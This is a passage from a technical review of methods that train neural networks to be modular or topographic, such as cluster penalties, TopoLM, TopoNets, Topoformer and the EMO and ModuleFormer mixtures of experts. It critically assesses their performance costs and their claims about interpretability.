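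The correct number matters because the circuits are small. By the layer sizes that Golechha and colleagues list, the CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights, and its circuits contain around 1 per cent of them or less. That is at most about 2,700 weights, fewer than the 3,072 that training had already pushed towards zero. Pruning can remove near-zero weights without hurting accuracy, so the entire reduction in circuit size could come from this one layer, with the rest of the network as interconnected as before. Counting the remaining weights in each layer would show whether it does.

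Sparsity alone might explain the smaller circuits, as it explained most of the improvement with BIMT. Golechha and colleagues compared the modular network with one trained without the penalty, but not with one that had 3,072 weights removed from the same layer, by L1 or at random. If that network's circuits were just as small, the arrangement into modules wouldn't be the cause.

### Switching modules on and off

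Smaller circuits don't show whether the modules do different things, so the researchers tested this with two kinds of ablation. An ON-intervention keeps one module and sets the activations of all the others to zero, which tests whether the module is sufficient for a behaviour. An OFF-intervention sets only that module's activations to zero, which tests whether it is necessary.

On CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues at first thought the modules had clearly specialised. One module alone could recognise most of the ships, another most of the trucks and another the deer. Turning off the truck or deer module also sharply reduced accuracy on that class. They suggested that the ship module might respond to pointed fronts, because it also helped with airplanes and birds.

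A simpler possible explanation for these results is that the modules are biased towards certain classes. Accuracy on one class measures only how many of that class's images the network labels correctly, so a network that labels every image "ship" scores 100 per cent on ships and zero on everything else. Setting three quarters of a layer to zero can easily bias a network towards one or two classes, and the remaining module will then look specialised in them. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the module labels other images as ships.

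The chart also showed only the modular network. Any 16 neurons in an ordinary network will matter more for some classes than for others, so the pattern needs a baseline. In the third version of the paper, the researchers conclude that their modular networks show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones.

For GPT-2, they fine-tuned one model with the penalty and one without it on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 samples that the intact model had predicted correctly and ran each with only one of the four modules on. They then charted the samples by a number N from 1 to 4. The modular model had more samples with a low N and fewer with a high N than the ordinary model.

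The paper defines N in two incompatible ways. In the main text, N is the number of modules that a prediction needs, so a low N means that one or two modules are enough. In an appendix, N is the number of modules that fail when they work alone. Suppose modules A, B and C can each predict a word alone and D can't. By the appendix's definition, N is 1, but this reflects redundancy among three modules rather than specialisation by one. If exactly one of the four modules can predict the word alone, N is 3, which the main text treats as typical of a non-modular model.

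The appendix explains the calculation step by step, so its definition is probably the right one. If so, the chart that seemed to show specialisation showed overlap. Some of that overlap may not involve the modules, since the attention heads stayed active throughout. Switching off all four modules at once would show how many predictions needed them.

The numbers also changed between versions. In February 2025, Golechha and colleagues reported that about 1 per cent of samples depended on all four modules in the modular model, compared with 30 per cent in the ordinary one. In the third version, no single module is enough for about 80 per cent of samples. The modules therefore aren't redundant, but they haven't specialised as hoped either. To explain most predictions, a researcher would have to study at least two modules together, including whatever passes between them.

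The third version adds a test of Gemma, Google's family of language models, on chemistry questions. Ablating Gemma's modules didn't show the extra specialisation the researchers had looked for, and the modular Gemma answered the questions less well than the ordinary one.

### How the conclusion changed

Golechha presented the original work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, claiming in the title that training for modularity "aids interpretability". The first two versions of the longer paper made the same claim in their titles, and the second is dated 7 February 2025. The third version has a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. The researchers still report smaller circuits, but they now write that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

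The title of an early version could mislead someone who finds only that version, especially because the penalty and much of the evidence are the same across versions. The versions differ mainly in how the researchers interpret the ablations. In the early versions they inferred specialisation from what the modules could do alone, while in the third they ask whether the modules are more specialised than the parts of an ordinary network. The negative result is also fairly persuasive because the researchers designed the method and had good reason to hope for a positive one.

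The claim about performance cost should have changed more across versions than it did. In 2024, Golechha reported no decrease in overall performance for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Golechha and colleagues then extended the claim to all the models and tasks they had investigated. The third version still includes it even though the modular Gemma did worse, so the sentence may be left over from before the Gemma experiment.

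Even the earlier evidence that the penalty doesn't hurt performance is thin. The modular CIFAR-10 network reportedly scored above 95 per cent on every class, but networks this small usually score well under 80 per cent on unseen CIFAR-10 images, so the figure probably comes from training images, which a network can memorise. For GPT-2, the researchers plotted the loss on the training text, which has the same limitation. Modular addition is the exception, because they also measured the loss on examples the transformer hadn't seen, and it solved those too.

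In the 2024 paper, Golechha expected the trade-off between clusterability and performance to become harder with larger models and more difficult tasks. The Gemma result is consistent with that, although one model on one set of questions can't show how quickly the drop in performance grows.

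## Locality losses in language and vision models

Neuroscientists have given positions to the neurons of much larger networks than those trained with BIMT. In parts of the brain, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, which is called topography. Several researchers have trained language models and image classifiers with the same property, mainly to learn how it might arise in the brain. Most of their methods place each layer's neurons on a flat sheet and favour networks in which neighbours behave alike, rather than penalising long connections. This produces a smooth map in which one patch of neurons might respond to verbs and another to nouns. Modules are defined by how neurons are connected, so patches of neurons that respond to similar things aren't necessarily modules.

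### TopoLM: neighbours with similar activations

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design of GPT-2 small. The model has 12 transformer blocks with 16 attention heads each, and a width of 784 so that the output of each attention layer and each MLP fills a 28 × 28 grid. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it has about 130 million parameters.

The penalty compares two lists for each layer. The first, r, contains the correlation between the activations of each pair of units over a batch of text. The second, d, contains the inverse of the distance between the two units, which is larger for closer pairs. The penalty is

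spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and d).

The loss is 0 if the correlations between units rise exactly in line with inverse distance, about ½ if activations are unrelated to position, and 1 if the pattern is reversed.

Suppose units A, B and C sit in a row in that order. C's activations correlate at 0.8 with A's and with B's, but A's and B's correlate at only 0.2. The spatial loss is then 0.75. If C were in the middle, the loss would be 0, even though each unit would still respond to the same things.

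Rathi and colleagues trained the model to minimise the task loss plus 2.5 times the spatial loss of every layer. They chose 2.5 after a long search, because lower values didn't produce much of a map and higher ones interfered with the task. A layer of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so they saved computation by comparing units only within five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods at a time.

This penalty doesn't include the weights. Rathi and colleagues use it as a stand-in for wiring length, the brain's version of the connection cost in BIMT. The idea comes from models of the visual cortex, in which keeping the wiring short makes neurons with similar responses cluster together. Correlations are easy to calculate, even between units in the same layer of a transformer, which have no direct connections to measure. But the penalty rewards the clustering that short wiring is expected to produce,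 and a network can develop that clustering without having short wiring.

Each layer also has its own random assignment of units to grid positions, so each has to learn its own map. In the residual stream, each number keeps its place from layer to layer, so if a unit also had the same grid position in every layer, the model could learn one smooth pattern and pass it along. When Rathi and colleagues trained a version without the random positions, the same pattern spread through the whole network.

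### What TopoLM lost

Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM and an otherwise identical model without the spatial loss on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They stopped each run after its loss on held-out text rose three times in a row.

| Measure | TopoLM | Without spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| BLiMP, choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 0.71 | 0.76 |
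| GLUE, language tasks after fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score, prediction of brain recordings | 0.78 | 0.80 |

TopoLM's loss was 0.109 higher than the ordinary model's, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability about 10 per cent lower, on a geometric average. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.5, TopoLM lost about a fifth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. The TopoLM paper is therefore too generous when it concludes that the model's resemblance to the brain comes "at virtually no cost to performance".

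TopoLM scored three points higher on GLUE, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss may have prevented overfitting during fine-tuning. With only one model of each kind, the difference could also come from random initialization. Validation loss is a better measure of how much the penalty hurt performance, because it covers everything the models were trained to predict.

### TopoNets: neighbours with similar weights

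*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) applied a penalty called TopoLoss to the weights instead of the activations. It arranged a layer's output neurons on a sheet as close to square as possible. In GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, the first matrix of each MLP has 3,072 output neurons, which fit on a 48 × 64 sheet. The weights from any one input to those neurons then form an image on the sheet, with one weight per position.

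TopoLoss compares each picture with a blurred copy, made by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again:

TopoLoss = −(average cosine similarity between the pictures and their blurred copies),

total loss = task loss + τ × TopoLoss.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two pictures have the same pattern, whatever their overall brightness. Blurring changes a smooth picture very little, so smooth pictures have a lower loss. The parameter τ sets the strength of the loss, as λ does elsewhere.

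In a simplified example, four neurons sit in a row, and a blur replaces the first two weights with their average and does the same to the last two. If the weights from one input are 1, 0, 1, 0, blurring turns all four into 0.5, and the similarity between the original and blurred weights is 0.71. If the weights are 1, 1, 0, 0, blurring changes nothing and the similarity is 1. The two rows contain the same weights in a different order, so some of the improvement could come from the neurons' positions alone. But a real layer has hundreds of inputs, and a single ordering of the neurons is unlikely to make the weights from every input smooth. Training therefore also has to make neighbouring neurons' weights more alike.

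Deb and colleagues trained two language models and three kinds of image classifier. They trained the classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with 18 and 50 layers, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. ViT-b32 is a transformer for images. The researchers plotted performance at every strength of the locality loss but gave only a few values as numbers.

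| Network | Training data | Strengths τ | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | accuracy 25% below the baseline at τ = 50 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1, 30 | at τ = 1, about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18 |
| ViT-b32 | ImageNet | 10 | more accurate than ResNet-18s with similarly smooth maps |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Wikipedia | 1, 5, 10, 50 | BLiMP score comparable to the baseline |
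| NanoGPT, 125 million parameters | 10 billion tokens of web text | 0.5, 1, 50 | BLiMP score close to the baseline, with small drops as τ rises |

It isn't clear whether the percentages for ResNet-18 are percentage points or shares of the baseline's accuracy. The accuracy of an earlier topographic network, LLCNN-G, dropped by 41 per cent on the same scale, so TopoLoss improves on previous methods. At τ = 1, though, the penalty still cancelled most of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 would normally gain from having far more layers than a ResNet-18.

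The drop in performance also depends on how much of the network the penalty covers. When Deb and colleagues compared TopoLoss with an earlier method, applying TopoLoss to all the convolutional layers in the main blocks of a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by 7 per cent, but applying it in eight places reduced accuracy by only 3 per cent. In the language models, they applied it only to the first matrix of each MLP. Those matrices hold about 28 million of GPT-Neo's 125 million parameters, so the penalty didn't apply to more than three quarters of the model. The small drops for language models therefore don't show that the penalty does less harm in language models than in vision models.

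BLiMP is also a narrow test for a language model, since it only measures whether the model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. On NanoGPT, the drop didn't grow as the training data increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. Deb and colleagues hadn't yet tried TopoLoss on a model larger than these, but they expect no difficulty in doing so and report an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent in preliminary tests.

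### Smoothness through redundancy

TopoLoss affects a layer's activations as well as the layout of its units. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, and found that it was lower when the maps were smoother. The correlation between smoothness and effective dimensionality was −0.85 for the image classifiers and −0.96 for the language models.

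They also tested how well the networks performed after compression. They shrank the sheets in GPT-Neo's penalised layers so that groups of neighbouring neurons shared one set of weights. Removing 80 per cent of the weights in those layers reduced the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. Models with very smooth maps kept most of their performance, while the ordinary model did much worse.

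This is useful for compressing a model, and it suggests that the neighbouring neurons had become near-copies of one another. Someone could study a patch as if it were one neuron, which would shorten the work of interpretation, but ablating a single neuron becomes less informative. If a layer represents the same number of features in fewer independent directions, those features may also overlap more, which would make superposition worse. Deb and colleagues didn't test this.

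### Topoformer: local connections inside attention

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) changes the architecture of the attention heads instead of adding a penalty. Each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. An ordinary head multiplies each number in one token's query by the number in the same position in another token's key, then adds up the products. The higher this score, the more information moves between the two tokens.

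A Topoformer arranges the numbers in each query and key on a grid. Spatial querying multiplies each number in the key by the sum of the query numbers around the same position, then adds the products to get a score. Suppose the query is 1, 0, 0, 0, the key is 0, 1, 0, 0, and each sum covers a position and its immediate neighbours. An ordinary head scores this pair 0 because the two ones are in different positions, while spatial querying scores it 1. Neighbouring numbers in the query affect the score in similar ways, so training tends to give them similar roles.

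The second change, spatial reweighting, limits the matrix that processes the head's output so that each of the matrix's outputs can receive information only from nearby positions. Binhuraib and colleagues also used one attention head per layer instead of several, because the positions in separate heads wouldn't form a single map.

They first trained a one-layer network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary version was right 83 per cent of the time, the version with spatial querying 81 per cent, and the version with both changes 75 per cent. The version with both changes therefore made nearly 50 per cent more errors than the ordinary one.

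Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, for 12 hours on books and Wikipedia. On GLUE, ordinary BERT scored 78.1, BERT with one head per layer scored 76.9, and the Topoformer scored 75.3. Switching to one head therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points, and adding the two local constraints lowered it by another 1.6. The paper compares the Topoformer mainly with the one-head model, which isolates the effect of the constraints, but anyone replacing ordinary BERT with this design would lose the full 2.8 points.

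The loss was uneven across tasks. On judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, the score fell from 82.1 with one head to 75.1 with the local constraints, which accounts for almost half of the 1.6-point drop in the average. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the Topoformer did slightly better than the one-head model.

Some 2025 preprints on "localist" language models also use locality penalties, but these penalties restrict which tokens attend to each other. A model could attend to only a few tokens and still have no modules, because the penalties don't restrict which neurons process the information. The experiments are also small, so they provide little evidence about the drawbacks of modularity in large models.

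### What the maps were used for

Most of the experiments test whether the maps resemble those in the brain. Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM the verbs and nouns from a brain-scanning study and marked which units responded more to verbs and which to nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 for a random arrangement and approaches 1 when neighbours have similar values. Brain scanners can't record single neurons, so they also blurred the model's activations to imitate a scan.

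| Network | Moran's I for single units | Moran's I after simulated scanning |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The human scans scored 0.96. TopoLM is more clustered than the ordinary model by either measure, but blurring alone raised the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60. The scores for single units are therefore more relevant to interpretability.

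Smoothness may be a poor sign that a map has distinct functional patches. The Topoformer's map was smoother than TopoLM's, but only about 11 per cent of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs, and Rathi and colleagues found no distinct noun and verb patches in it. They caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the Topoformer had a different architecture and much less training data.

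As in human brain studies, TopoLM's verb and noun clusters were strong for concrete words (Moran's I of 0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23). Unlike the human language areas, TopoLM didn't respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The model without spatial loss didn't match the human pattern either.

Deb and colleagues found patches in their image classifiers that responded to faces, bodies and scenes. The face and body patches overlapped and the scene patches were separate, as in the human visual cortex. The networks also predicted recordings from the visual system better than TDANN, an earlier topographic network. At τ = 10, the topographic ResNet-18 scored higher than an ordinary ResNet-18 in two of the four brain regions, equal in one, and lower in the region most involved in recognising objects.

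Binhuraib and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 short sentences. The two main patterns of variation in the Topoformer's activations matched patterns in the readers' language areas. The same method could also match an ordinary transformer to the brain, so the local constraints only made it possible to draw the match as a map.

### Smooth maps without modules

A patch of similar neurons can look like a module even when nothing separates it from the rest of the network. Suppose units 1 and 2 in one layer respond to verbs, and units 3 and 4 respond to nouns. In the next layer, units 5 and 6 add up all four activations, while units 7 and 8 add the verb units and subtract the noun units. Both layers have two patches, because every unit has a neighbour that responds exactly as it does, but each unit in the second layer depends on both patches in the first.

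The weights, however, are not modular. Each of the sixteen is either 1 or −1, so any pairing of the first layer's patches with the second layer's puts only half of the squared weight inside the pairs, the share expected by chance. Nobody could study the verb units and units 5 and 6 as a separate network, because half of the input to units 5 and 6 comes from the noun units.

Parts of one circuit also often do different jobs, like the two attention heads described in the background section that complete a repeated sequence. Their activations may not be correlated. A smoothness penalty groups components with correlated activations, so it may not group these parts, even though they work together and should be in the same module.

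TopoLM's random positions scatter neighbours in one layer across the next layer's grid, so a patch doesn't continue through the model as a module would. Rathi and colleagues list the lack of a continuous sheet as a limitation because it prevents them from simulating how electrical stimulation spreads through brain tissue. They also kept all the connections between layers, which they consider an advantage over the Topoformer.

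The Topoformer comes closer to structural modularity because spatial reweighting removes connections, but only in one matrix per layer, and the MLPs can still mix information from every position. Even strictly local connections can form a continuous chain with no boundaries, as Liu feared they might with BIMT. The published results for TopoLM and TopoNets don't include Newman's Q, a normalised cut or the share of weight inside clusters, so it is unknown whether their spatial losses made the weights any more modular.

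### Did the maps help anyone understand the models?

The Topoformer work comes closest to testing interpretability. Binhuraib and colleagues assembled eight sets of 76 sentences, each set contrasting two conditions, such as living and non-living subjects or correct and incorrect grammar. They mapped which units responded more to one condition than the other. The maps had strong patterns for broad differences in meaning, including whether a sentence was concrete or abstract, but weak patterns for grammar.

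They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two conditions using the units' activations. It worked well for the broad differences in meaning, so the model represents them. But the classifier doesn't use the units' positions, so rearranging the grid wouldn't affect it, and its success isn't evidence that the map helped.

Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that the maps explained little. As in ordinary transformers, the average activations for contrasting sentences differed only by small deviations from a shared pattern. The researchers also report that units still helped represent several distinct concepts, and that the dimensions along which the maps were organised "were not easily interpreted".

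With TopoNets, a map did lead to an unexpected observation. Deb and colleagues estimated how many words each unit in GPT-Neo combines information from. Some patches of units used only a few words and others used longer stretches, but one cluster fitted neither of the mathematical curves used to describe these ranges. A researcher scanning a list of neurons might have missed it. Deb and colleagues didn't investigate what the cluster does, so it is only a lead for interpretability research. They also didn't directly test their conclusion that topography enhances "interpretability".

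The TopoLM and TopoNets experiments also didn't ablate a patch to see which behaviour failed, or check whether a circuit search became faster or found smaller circuits. Either test would need an ordinary model for comparison. Researchers can find the verb-selective units in an ordinary model with the statistical test Rathi and colleagues used on TopoLM, then switch them off together, wherever they are. To justify the lost performance, a spatial loss would have to make those units easier to find, or make the effects of switching them off more specific.

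Researchers who only want to see similar neurons side by side don't need a locality loss. Deb and colleagues describe earlier methods that rearrange the units of a trained network into a map without changing what it computes. They consider this a drawback because the network doesn't become more compact. For someone trying to understand an existing model, it is an advantage, because the model performs as well as before and the map describes the model they wanted to study.

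## Restricting each document to a pool of experts: EMO at 14 billion parameters

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a modular language model with 14 billion parameters, compared with about 130 million in TopoLM. They did this without penalising any weights, by changing the rule in a mixture of experts that decides which subnetworks process each token.

### Routing in a mixture of experts

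In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, which gives every expert a score for the current token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

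output = Σ pₜ(i) × Eᵢ(xₜ), summed over the k chosen experts.

Here xₜ is the list of numbers representing token t, pₜ(i) is the router's probability for expert i, and Eᵢ(xₜ) is that expert's output. EMO also has one shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router.

The model doesn't run the other experts for that token, so it can have far more parameters than it uses at once. The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token may use them. A single text usually uses most of the experts at some point, so someone who only wants help with mathematics has to load the whole model.

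Experts in the same layer have no connections to each other, so the architecture already separates their weights. But they all read from and write to the same residual stream and share the attention heads. The architecture also doesn't determine which experts work together, and Wang and colleagues tried to influence this.

### One pool for each document

Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. Wang and colleagues therefore let each document use only a limited pool of experts. The router first calculates its probabilities for all T tokens in the document. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability:

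D = the d experts with the largest values of (1/T) × Σ pₜ(i), summed over the document's tokens.

Experts outside the pool then get a probability of zero, and the rest are scaled up so that they add up to 1 again:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over all j in D, if expert i is in D, and 0 otherwise.

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest p̂.

Suppose a layer has ten experts, each token uses two, and the pool size is three. A very short document contains the tokens "The", "patient" and "recovered". The table gives the router's probabilities in per cent.

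| Expert | The | patient | recovered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 9 | 34 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| The other six together | 24 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Experts 2, 5 and 7 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. In an ordinary mixture of experts, "The" would go to experts 9 and 2. Expert 9 is outside the pool, so "The" goes to experts 2 and 5 instead. Dividing by the pool's total of 42 per cent raises expert 2's probability from 20 to 48 per cent and expert 5's from 12 to 29 per cent. The other tokens go to the same experts as they would in an ordinary mixture.

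Expert 9 may have been starting to specialize in the word "the". It now stops receiving that token in every document where the router scores different experts higher for most of the other tokens. Experts 2 and 5 have to learn to process "the" in medical text, along with everything else in those documents.

The average also includes tokens the model hasn't predicted yet, which is possible in training but not when the model writes new text. For new text, a user can instead make all the experts available or choose a subset in advance from a few example questions.

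EMO constrains routing during training rather than penalizing weights. Its loss has no term for the pool, so there is no λ to set. The pool size d controls how strict the constraint is, as λ does for a penalty. If d equals k, every token in a document must use the same experts, and if d equals the number of routed experts, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts. EMO still belongs in a comparison with modularity penalties because it also uses training to create modules, here groups of experts that work together, and because Wang and colleagues measured the effect on performance.

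### Load balancing and pool size

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which wastes the capacity of the rest. Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

balancing loss = n × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability.

This loss can work against the pools when it is computed on one document at a time. Suppose there are four experts and each token uses one. A medical document splits its tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and a legal document does the same with experts 3 and 4. For the medical document alone, the loss is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2, compared with 1 if all four experts received equal shares of the tokens. Training would push some of the medical tokens towards experts 3 and 4. Over both documents together, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is already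 1, so it doesn't push tokens out of their pools.

Large training runs spread the documents over many processors, and each processor normally calculates the balancing loss from only its own few documents. When Wang and colleagues did this, EMO's training became unstable. They fixed the instability by combining the values of fᵢ from all the processors, a method already used to train the Qwen 3 models. The loss then favours even use of the experts across documents but not within each one.

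A fixed pool size caused a different problem. A test model trained only with pools of 32 experts did worse when all 128 were available. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 36.6 per cent with 32 experts and 33.6 per cent with all 128. Wang and colleagues then drew the pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all 128. This raised the score with all 128 experts to 38.1 per cent, and the score with only eight from 29.6 to 33.7 per cent.

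### Does EMO match an ordinary mixture of experts?

The main model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. For comparison, they trained an ordinary mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. They repeated the comparison with 130 billion tokens.

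Scores below are percentages. MC9 is the average score on nine multiple-choice tests, and Gen5 is the average on five tests in which the model writes its own answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. OLMoE is an earlier public model with 64 experts, and the dense model has no experts but the same number of active parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | MC9 | Gen5 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
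|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5 trillion | 63.5 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary mixture | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| *Difference* | | −0.8 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary mixture | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
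| *Difference* | | −1.0 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

EMO does slightly better than the ordinary model on MMLU but worse on the other four measures, at both training lengths. Wang and colleagues are therefore a little generous when they write that EMO "matches" the ordinary model and that its structure doesn't reduce general performance.

The 1.8-point gap on Gen5 is the most convincing. The five tests have almost 40,000 questions in total, so the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the gap, and it is the same after 130 billion tokens of training as after 1 trillion. The 1.9-point gap on GSM8K is less certain because it amounts to about 25 of the test's 1,319 questions, which could be luck. It's also unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs, since there is only one model of each kind at each training length.

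Longer training didn't consistently widen or narrow the gaps. On GSM8K, the gap nearly doubled in percentage points, but only because both models had answered so few questions correctly at first. As a share of the ordinary model's score, it shrank from 19 per cent after 130 billion tokens to 14 per cent after 1 trillion.

The lost performance can also be expressed as training data. The ordinary model's Gen5 score rose by 8.7 points when its training data grew almost eightfold. If each doubling of the data added the same number of points, the ordinary model would have reached EMO's score of 57.9 after about 650 billion tokens, a third fewer than EMO needed. This is a rough estimate from two measurements, but it suggests that a small difference in scores can represent a lot of computing power.

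### Keeping a quarter of the experts

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted users to be able to load only the experts they need. For each subject, they ran a small set of example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked ones, without any further training. The last column of the table shows results for an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the pool constraint only for the final 50 billion tokens.

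| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, constraint added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 (50%) | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

With a quarter of their experts, EMO lost about 1 point and the ordinary model lost about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the ordinary model at about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

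EMO performed about as well with a simple method of selecting experts as with a more elaborate one, and five example questions were enough to find a good subset. Randomly chosen experts soon did no better than guessing as experts were removed. For the ordinary model, the elaborate method helped when many experts remained, but performance still collapsed with small subsets, so its experts apparently don't form self-sufficient groups that a better search could find.

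Adding the constraint late gave the ordinary model much of this ability in about 5 per cent of the training, which is useful to anyone who already has a trained mixture of experts. The resulting model scored 13.0 on GSM8K with all its experts, higher than EMO's 12.0.

These averages leave out the "other" category in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which covers questions that fit no particular subject. In the models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues consider this a natural result of localising abilities, since a miscellaneous task has no small group of relevant experts.

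The groups aren't fully independent, though. When Wang and colleagues took out a subset of 32 experts, trained it further and put it back, the full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset did on its own.

### What the groups correspond to

To see how EMO divides its work, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote a short description of each cluster. The descriptions of EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and reviews of films, music and books, while those of the ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

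The training rule made EMO use the same experts throughout a document, so it isn't surprising that tokens from one document end up in one cluster. The grouping by subject is a real finding, though, because the rule didn't require two documents about health to share experts. The router could have grouped documents by length or writing style instead.

The descriptions are weaker evidence than the clusters, because a language model can write a plausible description for almost any list of words. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people would agree with the descriptions or could use them to predict which cluster a new token belongs to.

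A second analysis avoids this problem by using predefined categories. Wang and colleagues ran 20 million web documents from 24 subject areas through both models and compared which experts each subject used. In the ordinary model, most pairs of subjects had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical use of the experts. In EMO, similarity was generally below 0.4, and related subjects scored higher than unrelated ones. This separation was much clearer in the later layers, with little of it in the early layers of either model.

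Both analyses show where tokens go, but not which experts the model depends on. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) shows the difference in an ordinary mixture of experts that also uses eight of 128 experts per token. The researchers chose six families of experts in advance, predicted which ability each supports, and ablated them one family at a time. Only the family for Arabic was reliably a module. For the other five, the result changed with the choice of text, performance measure or statistical threshold.

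In one kind of ablation test, keeping only a subject's experts preserved most of EMO's performance on that subject, so those experts are nearly sufficient for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future use could be switching off a subject's experts, such as those for gambling or hazardous biology, but they didn't test this. Removing the biology group might have little effect if other experts also encode some biology.

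They also didn't explain how any expert works, and being able to use a module separately doesn't make it understandable. A model reduced to 16 experts per layer still has about 1.9 billion parameters, many times the size of the networks in which researchers have traced small circuits. Wang and colleagues list easier monitoring among the possible benefits, since a mathematics answer that relies on the creative-writing experts might deserve a closer look. That warning would be useful even if nobody understood the experts.

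### ModuleFormer: one token at a time

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had tried to create modular experts three years earlier with a term in the loss. They replaced the usual balancing loss with

loss = average entropy of each token's routing − entropy of the overall use of experts.

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. With 32 experts, it ranges from 0 when one expert gets all the probability to 3.47 when all get equal shares. If the router sends each token to one expert with certainty and uses all 32 equally often overall, the loss is 0 − 3.47 = −3.47, its lowest possible value. If the router spreads each token's probability evenly across the experts, the loss is 3.47 − 3.47 = 0.

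This favours decisive routing, but it applies to each token separately. A router could reach the minimum by sending every comma to one expert and every "the" to another. EMO prevents this when the two experts aren't in the same pool, which may be why its groups follow subjects more closely.

Shen and colleagues found some specialisation by subject. Different kinds of text used more distinct sets of experts than they did in a model trained with a standard balancing loss. After training the model further on Python code, with an added loss that favoured using fewer experts, the researchers could remove 40 to 50 per cent of its parameters without lowering its score on a programming test.

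In their main results, Shen and colleagues compared their models only with dense ones, and a ModuleFormer with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as dense models with 1.3 billion. Wang and colleagues object that they made no other kind of comparison, but Shen and colleagues also trained a version with a standard balancing loss on 100 billion tokens. The version trained with their own loss predicted Wikipedia text better, with a perplexity of 17.5 instead of 18.2 (lower is better), and each version did better on some of the five other tests. The modular loss therefore did no obvious harm in that comparison.

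The objection does apply to the pruning test, where Wang and colleagues compared removing experts with only one alternative, removing whole layers. They also tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, but their version did no better than an ordinary mixture of experts and deteriorated sharply when fewer than 40 per cent of its experts were kept.

### Monet: a quarter of a million experts

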